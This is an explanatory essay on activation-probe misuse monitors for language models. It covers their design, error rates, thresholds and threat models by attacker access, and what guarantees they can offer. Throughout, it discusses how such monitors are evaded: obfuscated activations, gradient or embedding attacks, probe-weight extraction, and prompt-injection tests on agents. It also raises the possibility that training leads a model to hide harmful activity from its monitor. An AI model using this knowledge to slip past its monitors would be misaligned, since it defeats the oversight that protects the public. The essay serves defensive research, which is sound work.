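# What activation-based misuse monitors can guarantee against attackers with different levels of access

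## What does an activation-based misuse monitor read, and how is it judged?

An activation-based misuse monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model. It reads the numbers the model computes while processing text and flags exchanges (a user's prompt and the model's reply) that look like harmful use. Harmful use here mostly means seeking help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past this training, so a monitor provides a second safeguard. When it flags an exchange, the company can block it, log it or pass it on for a closer check. Google has put such monitors into public versions of its Gemini models, and Anthropic has run one on the traffic of its Claude models. How much protection a monitor gives depends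 on the attacker's access. Some attackers can only type prompts, while others can retrain the model or have a full copy of it. In the extreme case, the adversary is the model itself.

### From activations to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It may hold several thousand numbers, and by the middle of the stack it reflects much of the preceding text as well as the token itself.

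A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, a developer runs thousands of labelled texts through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b, but not the model, until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low. Developers differ over which layer to read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of every layer of a Claude model into one list and found that performance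 fell when they used fewer layers.

A prompt of a thousand tokens produces a thousand scores, which the developer has to combine into one. Taking the mean works badly on long inputs. If 20 tokens score 0.9 and the other 980 score 0.05, the mean is 0.067, barely above the level of harmless text. Taking the maximum preserves the 0.9, but a single stray word can then trigger the alarm.

One compromise is to smooth the scores and then take the maximum. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving average in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. If the average starts at zero, a single token with a score of 1 raises it only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. They tested how well probes detected prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The plain mean did worse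 than the smallest separate classifier they tried, while the smoothed probe roughly matched a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model.

The best rule depends on the data. McKenzie's team wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. On this task, probes that took every token into account did best, while a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had to handle prompts of up to a million tokens and favoured designs closer to a maximum.

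The last step is a threshold: the monitor flags any exchange whose final score reaches it.

### Reading the prompt or the reply

Some probes read only the prompt, so they can classify it before the model generates any output. The developer must still choose which token to read. Chat software wraps the user's text in fixed template tokens, the last of which open the model's turn. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared two positions in fifteen open models: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. The score at the instruction token mostly reflected the request, while the score at the template token closely followed whether that particular model was about to refuse. A probe at the template token can detect more, but it is a poor check on the model because its score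 tends to drop on the harmful requests that the model would answer.

Other probes keep reading while the model writes its answer. They are better at detecting disguised requests, because some become recognisable only once the answer begins, though part of the answer may already have reached the user by then. They are also harder to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless stretch. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to assign a 50% probability of harm to any opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share.

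Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it. Training then barely penalizes the probe for a low score on a harmless opening, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training so that an isolated spike would not count as harm. When running the probe, they used a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

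### Why developers want probes

The main advantage of monitoring activations is that it takes little extra computation, because the language model computes them anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many. Reading the activations also takes very little time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found no measurable delay from capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model while it processed a single request.

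A second language model costs much more to run than a probe. Kramár's team notes that one as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving each request. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first classifiers for this purpose, which were separate language models, raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic puts the overhead of its newer system, in which a probe screens first, at roughly 1%.

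Developers also hope that activations reveal things a reader of the text would miss, and Anthropic compares them to the model's "gut intuitions". There is some evidence that probes at least make different mistakes from text classifiers. The scores of Anthropic's probe agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But Gao points out that a fixed model's activations are determined entirely by the text it has processed. An ideal classifier given the same text would therefore do at least as well as a probe. The advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation, because it uses processing that a much larger model has already done.

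### Error rates and thresholds

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful exchanges it flags. The miss rate is one minus recall. Lowering the threshold raises both the false-positive rate and recall. The monitor's operating point is the pair of these values at the threshold in use.

Research papers often emphasize a different number, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a random harmful exchange scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a deployed monitor has to use one, and AUROC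 doesn't give the monitor's recall or false-positive rate at that threshold.

AUROC can be misleading because it gives little weight to low false-positive rates. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis, so a monitor that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.999. For a service with millions of benign users, that range may be the only part of the curve that matters. Cunningham and Peng's team therefore measured the area on a logarithmic scale, between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

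Measured results show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. The linear probe that Mishra and colleagues tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts similar to its training data. On reworded prompts, its AUROC fell to 0.81, and it caught about 31% of the harmful prompts while flagging roughly 4.5% of the benign ones.

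Gao gives a starker example, in which an AI agent read tool results containing planted instructions and a probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of up to ten and set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The sample is small, and grouping the attempts makes the test stricter than judging each alone, but a reader could not have predicted this result from the AUROC.

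How checks are grouped matters because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and twenty do so 64% of the time. A probe that scores a reply token by token makes hundreds of checks, so its false-positive rate means little unless the developer measures it over whole exchanges and sets the threshold on the highest score in each.

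Setting the threshold also takes data. Under Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent benign examples to certify, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate of 5% or less, and about 3,000 to certify a rate of 0.1% or less. The certification holds only while real traffic resembles the sample. In the agent test, for example, thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10% produced rates between 18.7% and 20%.

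The right threshold depends partly on which mistake is worse. Kramár's team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Anthropic instead prioritized catching harmful requests in the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The document does not specify whether those classifiers read activations. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

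### When harm is rare

Harmful requests make up a tiny share of traffic, so even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges. Only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. The table shows results for different operating points on the same traffic, and its last row uses the recall that McKenzie's probe reached at a 1% false-positive rate.

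| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 43% | 1% | 43 | about 100,000 | 0.04% |

Perfect recall barely raises the share of flags that are correct, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate raises it about ninefold. Even after that cut, more than nine flags in ten would be mistakes. A company that refused every request a probe flagged would mostly refuse innocent users, so a flag usually triggers a closer check instead.

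The common arrangement is a two-stage cascade, in which a probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. A false alarm from the probe then uses some computing time, but the user need never notice it, so the developer can set a much lower threshold for the probe. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, far too high for a monitor that blocks users directly, could be acceptable in a first filter. The average compute per exchange is the probe's compute plus the classifier's compute multiplied by the fraction of exchanges escalated. If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and the classifier uses 25%, escalating 5% of exchanges brings the total to 1.35%.

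In the example above, suppose the second classifier confirms 90% of the real cases it receives and clears 99% of the false alarms. About 81 real flags and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for a team of human reviewers to read them all. But the second classifier receives only what the probe flags, so the whole system's recall can never exceed the probe's. As Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn, an attacker who can keep the probe's score low avoids the stronger classifier entirely.

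## What can each kind of attacker see and change?

Whether an attacker can keep a probe's score low depends on what they can do to the model and what they learn from each attempt. Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) counts the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is often either untestable or trivial to refute.

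Adversaries of misuse monitors all have much the same goal, which is to get harmful output that the monitor does not flag. They differ in their access, and four adversaries cover most of the range. A prompt-only user can only send text and see replies or refusals. A fine-tuning customer can also change a hosted model by submitting training data, but the provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers, or parameters, that training adjusts). A weight holder has a copy of the weights and can run and change it. The fourth adversary is the model itself, if its own computations come to hide harmful activity from the monitor. The table compares the four on five questions.

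| | Prompt-only user | Fine-tuning customer | Weight holder | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can they put in? | Text | Text and training data | Text, training data and raw internal values | Only the text it generates, which it then reads as input |
| What can they read back? | Replies and refusals | Replies, refusals and training statistics | Everything in their copy, including activations and gradients | The text so far and its own activations, but no monitor score |
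| Can they change the weights? | No | Yes, through the provider's training service | Yes, but only in their copy | Not directly, though training shapes them |
| Who runs the monitor? | The provider | The provider | The weight holder, if anyone | The developer |
| Who moves last? | Usually the user | The customer, unless the provider updates the monitor after training | The weight holder | The developer, unless training continues after the monitor is built |

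### What comes back from the server

Providers differ in how much they tell a user whose request they block. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier that stops a reply returns a machine-readable "refusal" marker, a policy category such as "cyber", and a short explanation. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text, so a customer can tell which kind of safeguard stopped a request. Honest developers need this information to rephrase the request or try another model, but an attacker receives it too.

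The simplest case to analyse is a user who sees only whether each request was refused. Each attempt then reveals at most one bit about the monitor, so a thousand attempts reveal at most a thousand bits. A monitor that only logs exchanges reveals even less, because the user gets the same reply whether or not the monitor flags the exchange.

A user who sees the monitor's score learns more from each attempt, including how far a blocked request was from the threshold. Some commercial filters return scores. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes optional filters for Gemini that check each response for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and return a probability and a severity score for each category. The documentation describes these scores as rounded to one decimal place, but its sample output shows eight. These are general content filters, not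 the misuse probes that Kramár's team built, but they show that access to scores is a realistic condition to test.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, describes the attacker's access as an oracle, a function that takes an input and returns whatever the service would return. One version returns a confidence for every label, another returns only the top label, and a third stops answering after a fixed number of queries. A provider can approximate that limit by suspending accounts, if the attacker cannot simply open new ones.

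### Changing a model without holding it

A fine-tuning customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of its model on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples. The customer can also adjust settings such as the number of passes through the data. They get back loss and accuracy figures, a finished model to send prompts to, and saved versions from the last three passes. None of this exposes weights, activations or gradients.

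A customer may be able to choose the training objective as well as the data. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer provides a grader that assigns a numerical reward to each of the model's responses, and training then favours responses that score well.

OpenAI is closing this kind of access. According to its *Deprecations* page, in May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Google still offered fine-tuning for several Gemini models in July 2026, according to its documentation page *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, so fine-tuning customers remain a practical concern.

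Other fine-tuning services give customers more access. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, supplies the hardware and lets customers write their own training loop and loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. It works with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers can also download the weights of the versions they train, and those who do become weight holders.

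Someone who contributes only part of a training set has much less control. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish this contributor from the customer of a fine-tuning service and report that the contributor is the most common attacker in the work they survey. The contributor can slip samples into data that another party trains on, but does not edit the parameters directly and may never see the finished model. Their list of attackers also includes people who publish adapters, which are small files of weight changes that others download and merge into their own models. These publishers alter other people's models without taking part in training them.

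### Why the levels do not form a ladder

Within a single system, these adversaries can be ranked from weakest to strongest, and a defence against one also covers everyone weaker. Carlini and colleagues note, for example, that a defence that withstands white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, also withstands black-box attackers, who can only query it. This assumes that both attackers face the same defence, but someone who holds the model's weights and someone who can only send it prompts often do not.

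A weight holder can read every activation in a private copy of the model, retrain the copy and run it without a monitor. Changes to that copy don't affect the provider's server, where the monitor still runs on the provider's own model. To get anything past that monitor, the weight holder has to send text like any other user. A provider's claim about its server can therefore be true even if a similar claim about downloaded copies is false.

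The two kinds of access combine when a company hosts a model whose weights are public. Suppose a company offers Llama-3.3-70B with a probe like the one McKenzie's team trained. Its users can only send text to the monitored server, but they can run the same model on their own hardware and compute all the activations the probe reads, though they don't have the probe itself. Salem and colleagues call such cases grey-box, and include an attacker who knows the public model from which a private one was tuned. With a closed model, the closest an attacker can come is to practise on a different model, which *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) allows its black-box attackers to do. How well that works depends on how similar the two models are.

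That survey also classifies defenders by access. A black-box defender sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box defender can monitor a model's internal representations. An activation monitor needs white-box access, so a company that builds a product on another firm's closed model normally has to rely on that firm's probes or use a text classifier.

The model itself doesn't fit any of these levels of access. Unless a developer gives it the means, it cannot query the monitor, compute gradients of the monitor's score or keep notes from one exchange to the next, so in those respects it can do less than a prompt-only user. But training shapes all of its weights. If the developer penalises exchanges that the monitor flags, training may favour weights that produce low scores over weights that produce harmless behaviour, even if nobody intends this.

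Formal treatments tend to leave this case out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by flags for whether the attacker can see the model, tamper with what it learns from, or tamper with what it receives in use. The paper defines security as covering malicious actors "other than the model itself" and classes harm from the model's own failings as a matter of safety. It does not model grey-box attackers either, so its scheme does not exactly describe the user of a hosted open-weight model.

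### The order of moves

In deployment, the provider usually releases a monitor first, and attackers then look for its weaknesses. A developer who tests a monitor on a collection of old jailbreaks reverses this order, because the attacks existed before the monitor did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) followed the deployment order and got past all twelve defences they examined, although the original papers had mostly reported near-zero success for attackers. Carlini and colleagues had already dismissed tests against attackers who do not know about the defence as a "bare-minimum".

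On a hosted service, a provider can retrain its monitor on the attacks it finds, and attackers can then adapt to the new monitor. This cycle can repeat many times, but how often the provider updates its monitor depends on its policy. Google does not update its configurable content filters for a model version after releasing it, so attackers have a fixed target while that version stays in service. A weight holder has a fixed target permanently, because the developer cannot patch a copy it does not control.

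With fine-tuning, whether the provider or the customer acts last depends on what the provider does after training. The provider can test the monitor on the changed model, and retrain it if necessary, before the customer sends any prompts. If it keeps a frozen probe, one that stays the same while the model changes, the customer acts last by choosing the training data. Even if the provider retrains its probe, the customer can then adapt prompts to the new monitor, like any ordinary user of the tuned model.

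The developer fits the probe after all training has finished, so any changes an attacker makes to the model during training come before the probe. Any later update changes the model after the probe has been fitted.

### What a test at one level shows about another

Published results depend heavily on these details, and Li and colleagues warn that whether two methods can be compared at all depends on their assumptions about attackers and defenders. Experiments on activation monitors often give the attacker a power that no text interface provides, such as control over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. Text input to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can only select from 100,000 such lists, but an experimenter who feeds in raw embeddings can choose any values, including ones that no text could produce.

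Another such power is access to gradients, which show how much a small change to each number would raise or lower an output, such as the monitor's score. Computing the gradient of a probe's score requires the weights of both the model and the probe, and a prompt-only user has neither.

A probe that fails when an experimenter supplies raw embeddings may still work against an attacker who can only enter text. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that an attacker can directly control a model's input features, and they name language modelling as a field where this can be difficult. The embedding experiment still shows that the model can produce harmful output while the probe's score stays low, though whether any prompt would cause this remains unknown.

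Good results should carry over more easily, since a monitor that resists an attacker with more powers should also resist one with fewer. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are the most common kind because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately. This inference is weaker for language models. Nasr and colleagues find automated gradient-based methods unreliable on text and report that skilled people often do better without gradients. A monitor may survive a white-box search only because the search was poor, so the result is weak evidence that it would survive a patient human writing prompts by hand.

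"Scores" can mean two different things. Nasr and colleagues define a middle setting, between full access and output alone, in which the attacker sees the model's own output scores, such as the probability of each possible next token. A misuse monitor's score is a separate number, and a service might reveal either one without the other.

### What is the key?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Machine learning researchers have adopted the principle. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows the inner workings of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a somewhat weaker minimum, that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. There is little reason to make an exception for probes,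 since researchers at Google and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how they build theirs.

A defender may still keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker not be able to extract it by querying the system. It is not obvious what could serve as this secret for a probe.

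A provider can easily replace the threshold but can't rely on keeping it secret. The threshold sets the false-positive rate, so the provider has little freedom to move it, and anyone who sees scores alongside refusals can soon estimate it.

The probe's own weights are a better candidate, because retraining a probe takes little compute. But retraining a linear probe on the same data gives nearly the same weights, because standard training has essentially one best solution. Kramár and colleagues found that non-linear probes vary a good deal with their random starting values, and they used this variation by training many probes and keeping the best. A provider could use it to replace a leaked probe, but the replacement would have learned the same property from the same examples and might miss many of the same prompts.

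Attackers may also try to extract the probe's weights. A one-bit refusal reveals little about thousands of weights, but exact scores reveal far more to an attacker who can also compute the activations. An attacker can do almost nothing against a good cipher without the key, but can evade a probe by finding one prompt it misses, without learning any of its weights.

Carlini and colleagues explicitly allow defenders to use randomness if they generate it anew each time the system runs. A provider could train many probes and pick one at random for every exchange. An attacker who knew the whole collection still couldn't predict which probe would come next, but the scheme would help only with prompts on which the probes disagree.

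For a closed model, the monitor's main protection is probably the secrecy of the model's weights, since an outsider cannot compute the activations that the probe reads without them. The weights are hard to extract through a text interface, but they are also very hard to replace if they leak, because the provider would have to train a new model. A provider that hosts an open-weight model lacks this protection because the weights are already public.

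## What would count as a guarantee, and can one exist?

A provider would like to promise that nobody can get harmful output past its monitor. Unless the monitor's miss rate is exactly zero, that promise is false, because enough attempts will eventually turn up a miss. A promise with a chance of being true has to name the attackers it covers, limit their effort and allow for some failures:

*For every attacker with access A and effort at most B, the chance of undetected harm is at most ε, at a false-positive rate of at most α.*

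Access A might be prompting alone, or it might include fine-tuning. Effort B can be measured in attempts, hours of work or computing. The limit ε applies to everything the attacker does within that budget, so it is stricter than a limit on each attempt. The condition on α rules out a monitor that never misses anything because it flags every exchange.

A guarantee differs from a test result in that it holds for every attacker. It covers attackers who know the monitor and design their inputs around it, even with methods nobody has thought of yet. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same requirement to define when a defender can detect a hidden trigger in a model. The defender has to win against every possible attacker strategy.

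Harm goes undetected only if the model gives a harmful answer and the monitor misses it. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the chance of both only if the failures are independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested a linear probe on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, using 647 harmful requests in indirect wording. The model answered 53% of them in at least one of eight tries. The probe missed 57%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Multiplying these figures gives 30%, but the model answered and the probe missed about 42% of the requests. The actual share was higher because the probe caught only 21% of the requests that the model answered, compared with 67% of those it refused.

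### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer runs a monitor on 299 benign exchanges, drawn independently from real traffic, and it flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, each exchange would pass with probability 0.99, and all 299 would pass with probability

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of producing no false positives on 299 harmless exchanges. A developer who sees that result can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With 298 exchanges, the probability at a 1% rate is 0.05004, slightly above the 5% limit.

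For any other rate p, the developer needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05, or roughly 3/p when p is small. The same formula gives Gao's sample sizes. A single flag in the sample raises the required sample size by more than half.

| Rate to rule out | Exchanges needed with no flags | Exchanges needed with one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
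| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The calculation assumes that the exchanges are independent, which 299 messages from ten users would not be. It also assumes that the developer did not test several probes and report only the best result. Suppose a developer tests 20 probes, each with a true false-positive rate of 1%, whose errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them flags none of the 299 exchanges is about 64%, so a developer who reported only the probe with the fewest flags would often make a false claim. The developer can, however, set a single probe's threshold just above the highest of the 299 scores, and the same bound still applies to new traffic.

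A random sample is the right kind of evidence for α. Benign users mostly aren't trying to set off the monitor, so future benign traffic should closely resemble current traffic, at least until the provider updates the model or its users change.

The same arithmetic applies to misses. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 harmful exchanges drawn at random from one source, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 0.1% of harmful exchanges from that source. Harmful examples are much harder to collect than benign ones. Karne combined three public benchmarks to get 647, and catching all of them would show only that the miss rate is at most about 0.46%, at the same confidence level.

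A bigger problem is that attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Suppose there are a million ways to word a certain harmful request and the monitor misses 1,000 of them. Its miss rate on a random sample will be about 0.1%, whether those 1,000 wordings have nothing in common or all share an obvious feature, so the rate doesn't measure how hard they are to find. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it with others, and the miss rate for anyone who uses it is 100%.

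An attacker who can make many attempts can get past a monitor with a low miss rate even by guessing blindly. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, an attacker who draws harmful prompts at random has a 63% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. So the attacker needs about as many attempts to find a miss as the developer needed to certify the rate. The model may still refuse a prompt that the monitor misses, but Karne's results suggest that probes disproportionately miss the prompts the model answers.

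### What failed attacks prove

An effort-based claim is that people tried to get past the monitor for a stated number of hours and none succeeded. Companies get such figures from red-teaming, in which they invite or pay people to attack their systems. Red-teaming gives better evidence about ε than a random sample of harmful prompts, because the testers choose their inputs and can learn from each refusal.

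Turning hours of testing into a bound requires an assumption about how attackers make progress. The simplest is that they succeed at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no success in T hours is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After 3,000 hours without a success, the developer can say with 95% confidence that λ is at most 0.001, or one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people who each spent ten hours attacking the deployed system would succeed ten times on average.

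The rate is unlikely to be constant, since people build on what they learn, and one tester may be far more skilled than another. Counting people instead of hours may be safer. If 30 testers each spend 100 hours and all fail, we can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of similar people would succeed in 100 hours. If 300 testers each spend ten hours and all fail, the bound is about 1%, but it covers only people who give up after ten hours. Both programmes total 3,000 hours, so a reader needs to know how many testers took part and how long each spent to work out which claim the developer can make.

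Either calculation treats the testers as a random draw from the people who will attack the system later. Paid testers may have more skill than a typical attacker and less motivation than a determined one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) go further in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness, writing that testing known cases provides no information about untested ones. That seems too strong here, because an easy attack is less likely to exist if many capable people have failed to find one. But the warning is fair for attackers with unusual skills or new methods, and the results of Nasr and colleagues support it.

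### How far an activation can move

A worst-case claim covers every input within some limit and rests on a proof, so it needs no sample. For a linear probe the proof is short. The probe computes w·h + b, so changing the activation from h to h + δ changes the score by w·δ. The size of that product is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. An exchange that scores above the threshold therefore stays flagged as long as

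‖δ‖ < (score − threshold) / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the probe's margin on that exchange. If the score is 12, the threshold is 2 and ‖w‖ is 5, the margin is 2, and no shorter change to h can flip the verdict. No larger distance can be guaranteed, because moving h a distance of 2 directly against w lowers the score to exactly the threshold. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the same result for a threshold of zero.

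This guarantee has no confidence level and makes no assumption about the attacker's skill. But it covers changes to activations, which a prompt-only user can make only by changing words. The formula does not limit how far a changed word can move an activation, so a single one could move it much further than 2. A reworded prompt may also have a different number of tokens, in which case there is no obvious way to match the new activations with the old.

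To extend the bound to inputs, a developer would need a number L, called a Lipschitz bound, such that changing the input by a distance d never moves the activation by more than L × d. Dividing the margin by L would give a safe distance for inputs. But standard language models use attention, in which each token draws on earlier ones, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that ordinary attention has no finite L that holds for all inputs.

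Researchers can modify the architecture so that a finite L exists. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for models with up to 145 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When they kept L for the whole network below 10, the model's accuracy on internet text was 21%, against 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the proven bound rise to 10^264. Dividing a margin of 2 by that bound gives a guarantee too small to be useful. The model was probably much less fragile than the bound implies, because the proof combines the worst case of every component. The researchers found that the model operated far from that worst case, with no activation entry above 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

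Tighter calculations are possible for small pieces of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses how far the output of a single attention head, one of 144 in the small model GPT-2, can move along a chosen direction, which could be the direction a probe reads. When the tokens can vary over continuous ranges, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The calculation becomes efficient if someone lists the permitted substitutions for each token. A developer could then prove a limit on one head's output for those substitutions, but a probe's input depends on many heads and other components, and an attacker can use words that aren't on the list.

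Even a perfect calculation of this kind would cover only changes of limited size. Research on worst-case robustness developed around image classifiers, where that limit makes sense because an attacker wants to change a picture so slightly that nobody notices. But someone seeking help with a weapon has no reason to stay close to a prompt that the monitor already catches.

As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate also shows only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. A harmful exchange that the probe misses has a margin too, and the probe will still miss it after any change smaller than that margin.

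### One behaviour, many activations

A toy model shows how a probe can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, h1 and h2, and the model's output is harmful exactly when h1 + h2 > 1. In all the examples the developer has collected, h1 and h2 happen to be equal, so harm occurs exactly when h1 > 0.5. The developer therefore ends up with a probe that uses only h1 and flags anything above 0.5. The probe makes no mistakes on these examples or on any new ones in which h1 = h2. It would catch all of 3,000 harmful test cases from the same source, and the developer could certify a miss rate below 0.1%.

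At the activation (0.2, 0.9), the sum is 1.1, so the output is harmful, but the probe reads 0.2 and does not flag it. The margin formula certifies this mistake as robust, because the activation would have to move by at least 0.3 before the probe flagged it. The probe also makes the opposite error at (0.7, 0.1), where it flags harmless output.

The share of harmful activations this probe misses depends on how the activations are chosen. It misses none when h1 = h2. If activations were spread evenly over the unit square, it would miss 25% of the harmful ones. If an attacker could always reach points like (0.2, 0.9), it would miss all of them.

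More examples with h1 = h2 would not help. Suppose the true rule were h1 + 3h2 > 2. Those examples would all have the same labels as before, so no training method could use them to tell the two rules apart. The developer would need examples in which h1 and h2 differ, and would first have to realise that such cases exist.

A probe that read h1 + h2 would have no gap for an attacker to find. More generally, a guarantee would need the probe to read the quantity that causes the harm. Suppose harmful output requires that quantity to exceed some value, and the monitor flags every exchange in which it does. Then ε is zero for every attacker who leaves the model unchanged, however much effort they spend. If the probe instead reads something that accompanies the cause in the training data, the guarantee holds only while the two continue to occur together.

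Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for a probe's score to differ from the model's behaviour. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) shows that activations in real models can produce harmful behaviour while a probe scores them as benign, although the model performed worse on a complex task.

Karne's results show a similar gap, though nobody deliberately searched for one. The probes responded partly to how bluntly a request was worded, and bluntness presumably accompanies harmful intent in most training data, much as h1 accompanied h2. The model's internal representation of harm also weakened when the wording was softer, even though the intent was the same. So even a probe that measured this representation perfectly would miss harmful requests that the model represents as harmless and answers.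 An answer is harmful because of what a person can do with it, and the model can write such an answer without representing it as harmful anywhere in its activations.

### What cryptography rules out

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no general guarantee exists for filters that sit outside the model. The paper studies prompt filters, which read each prompt and either reject it or pass it to the model. It shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones.

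The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The filter works from outside. Its developer may send the model as many test prompts as they like while building the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's weights or activations when it runs.
- The filter is much weaker than the model. In the formal version, the model takes time roughly proportional to t for each token, and the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^c, for some constant c between 0 and 1. If c were one half and t a million, this would mean filters limited to around a thousand steps.
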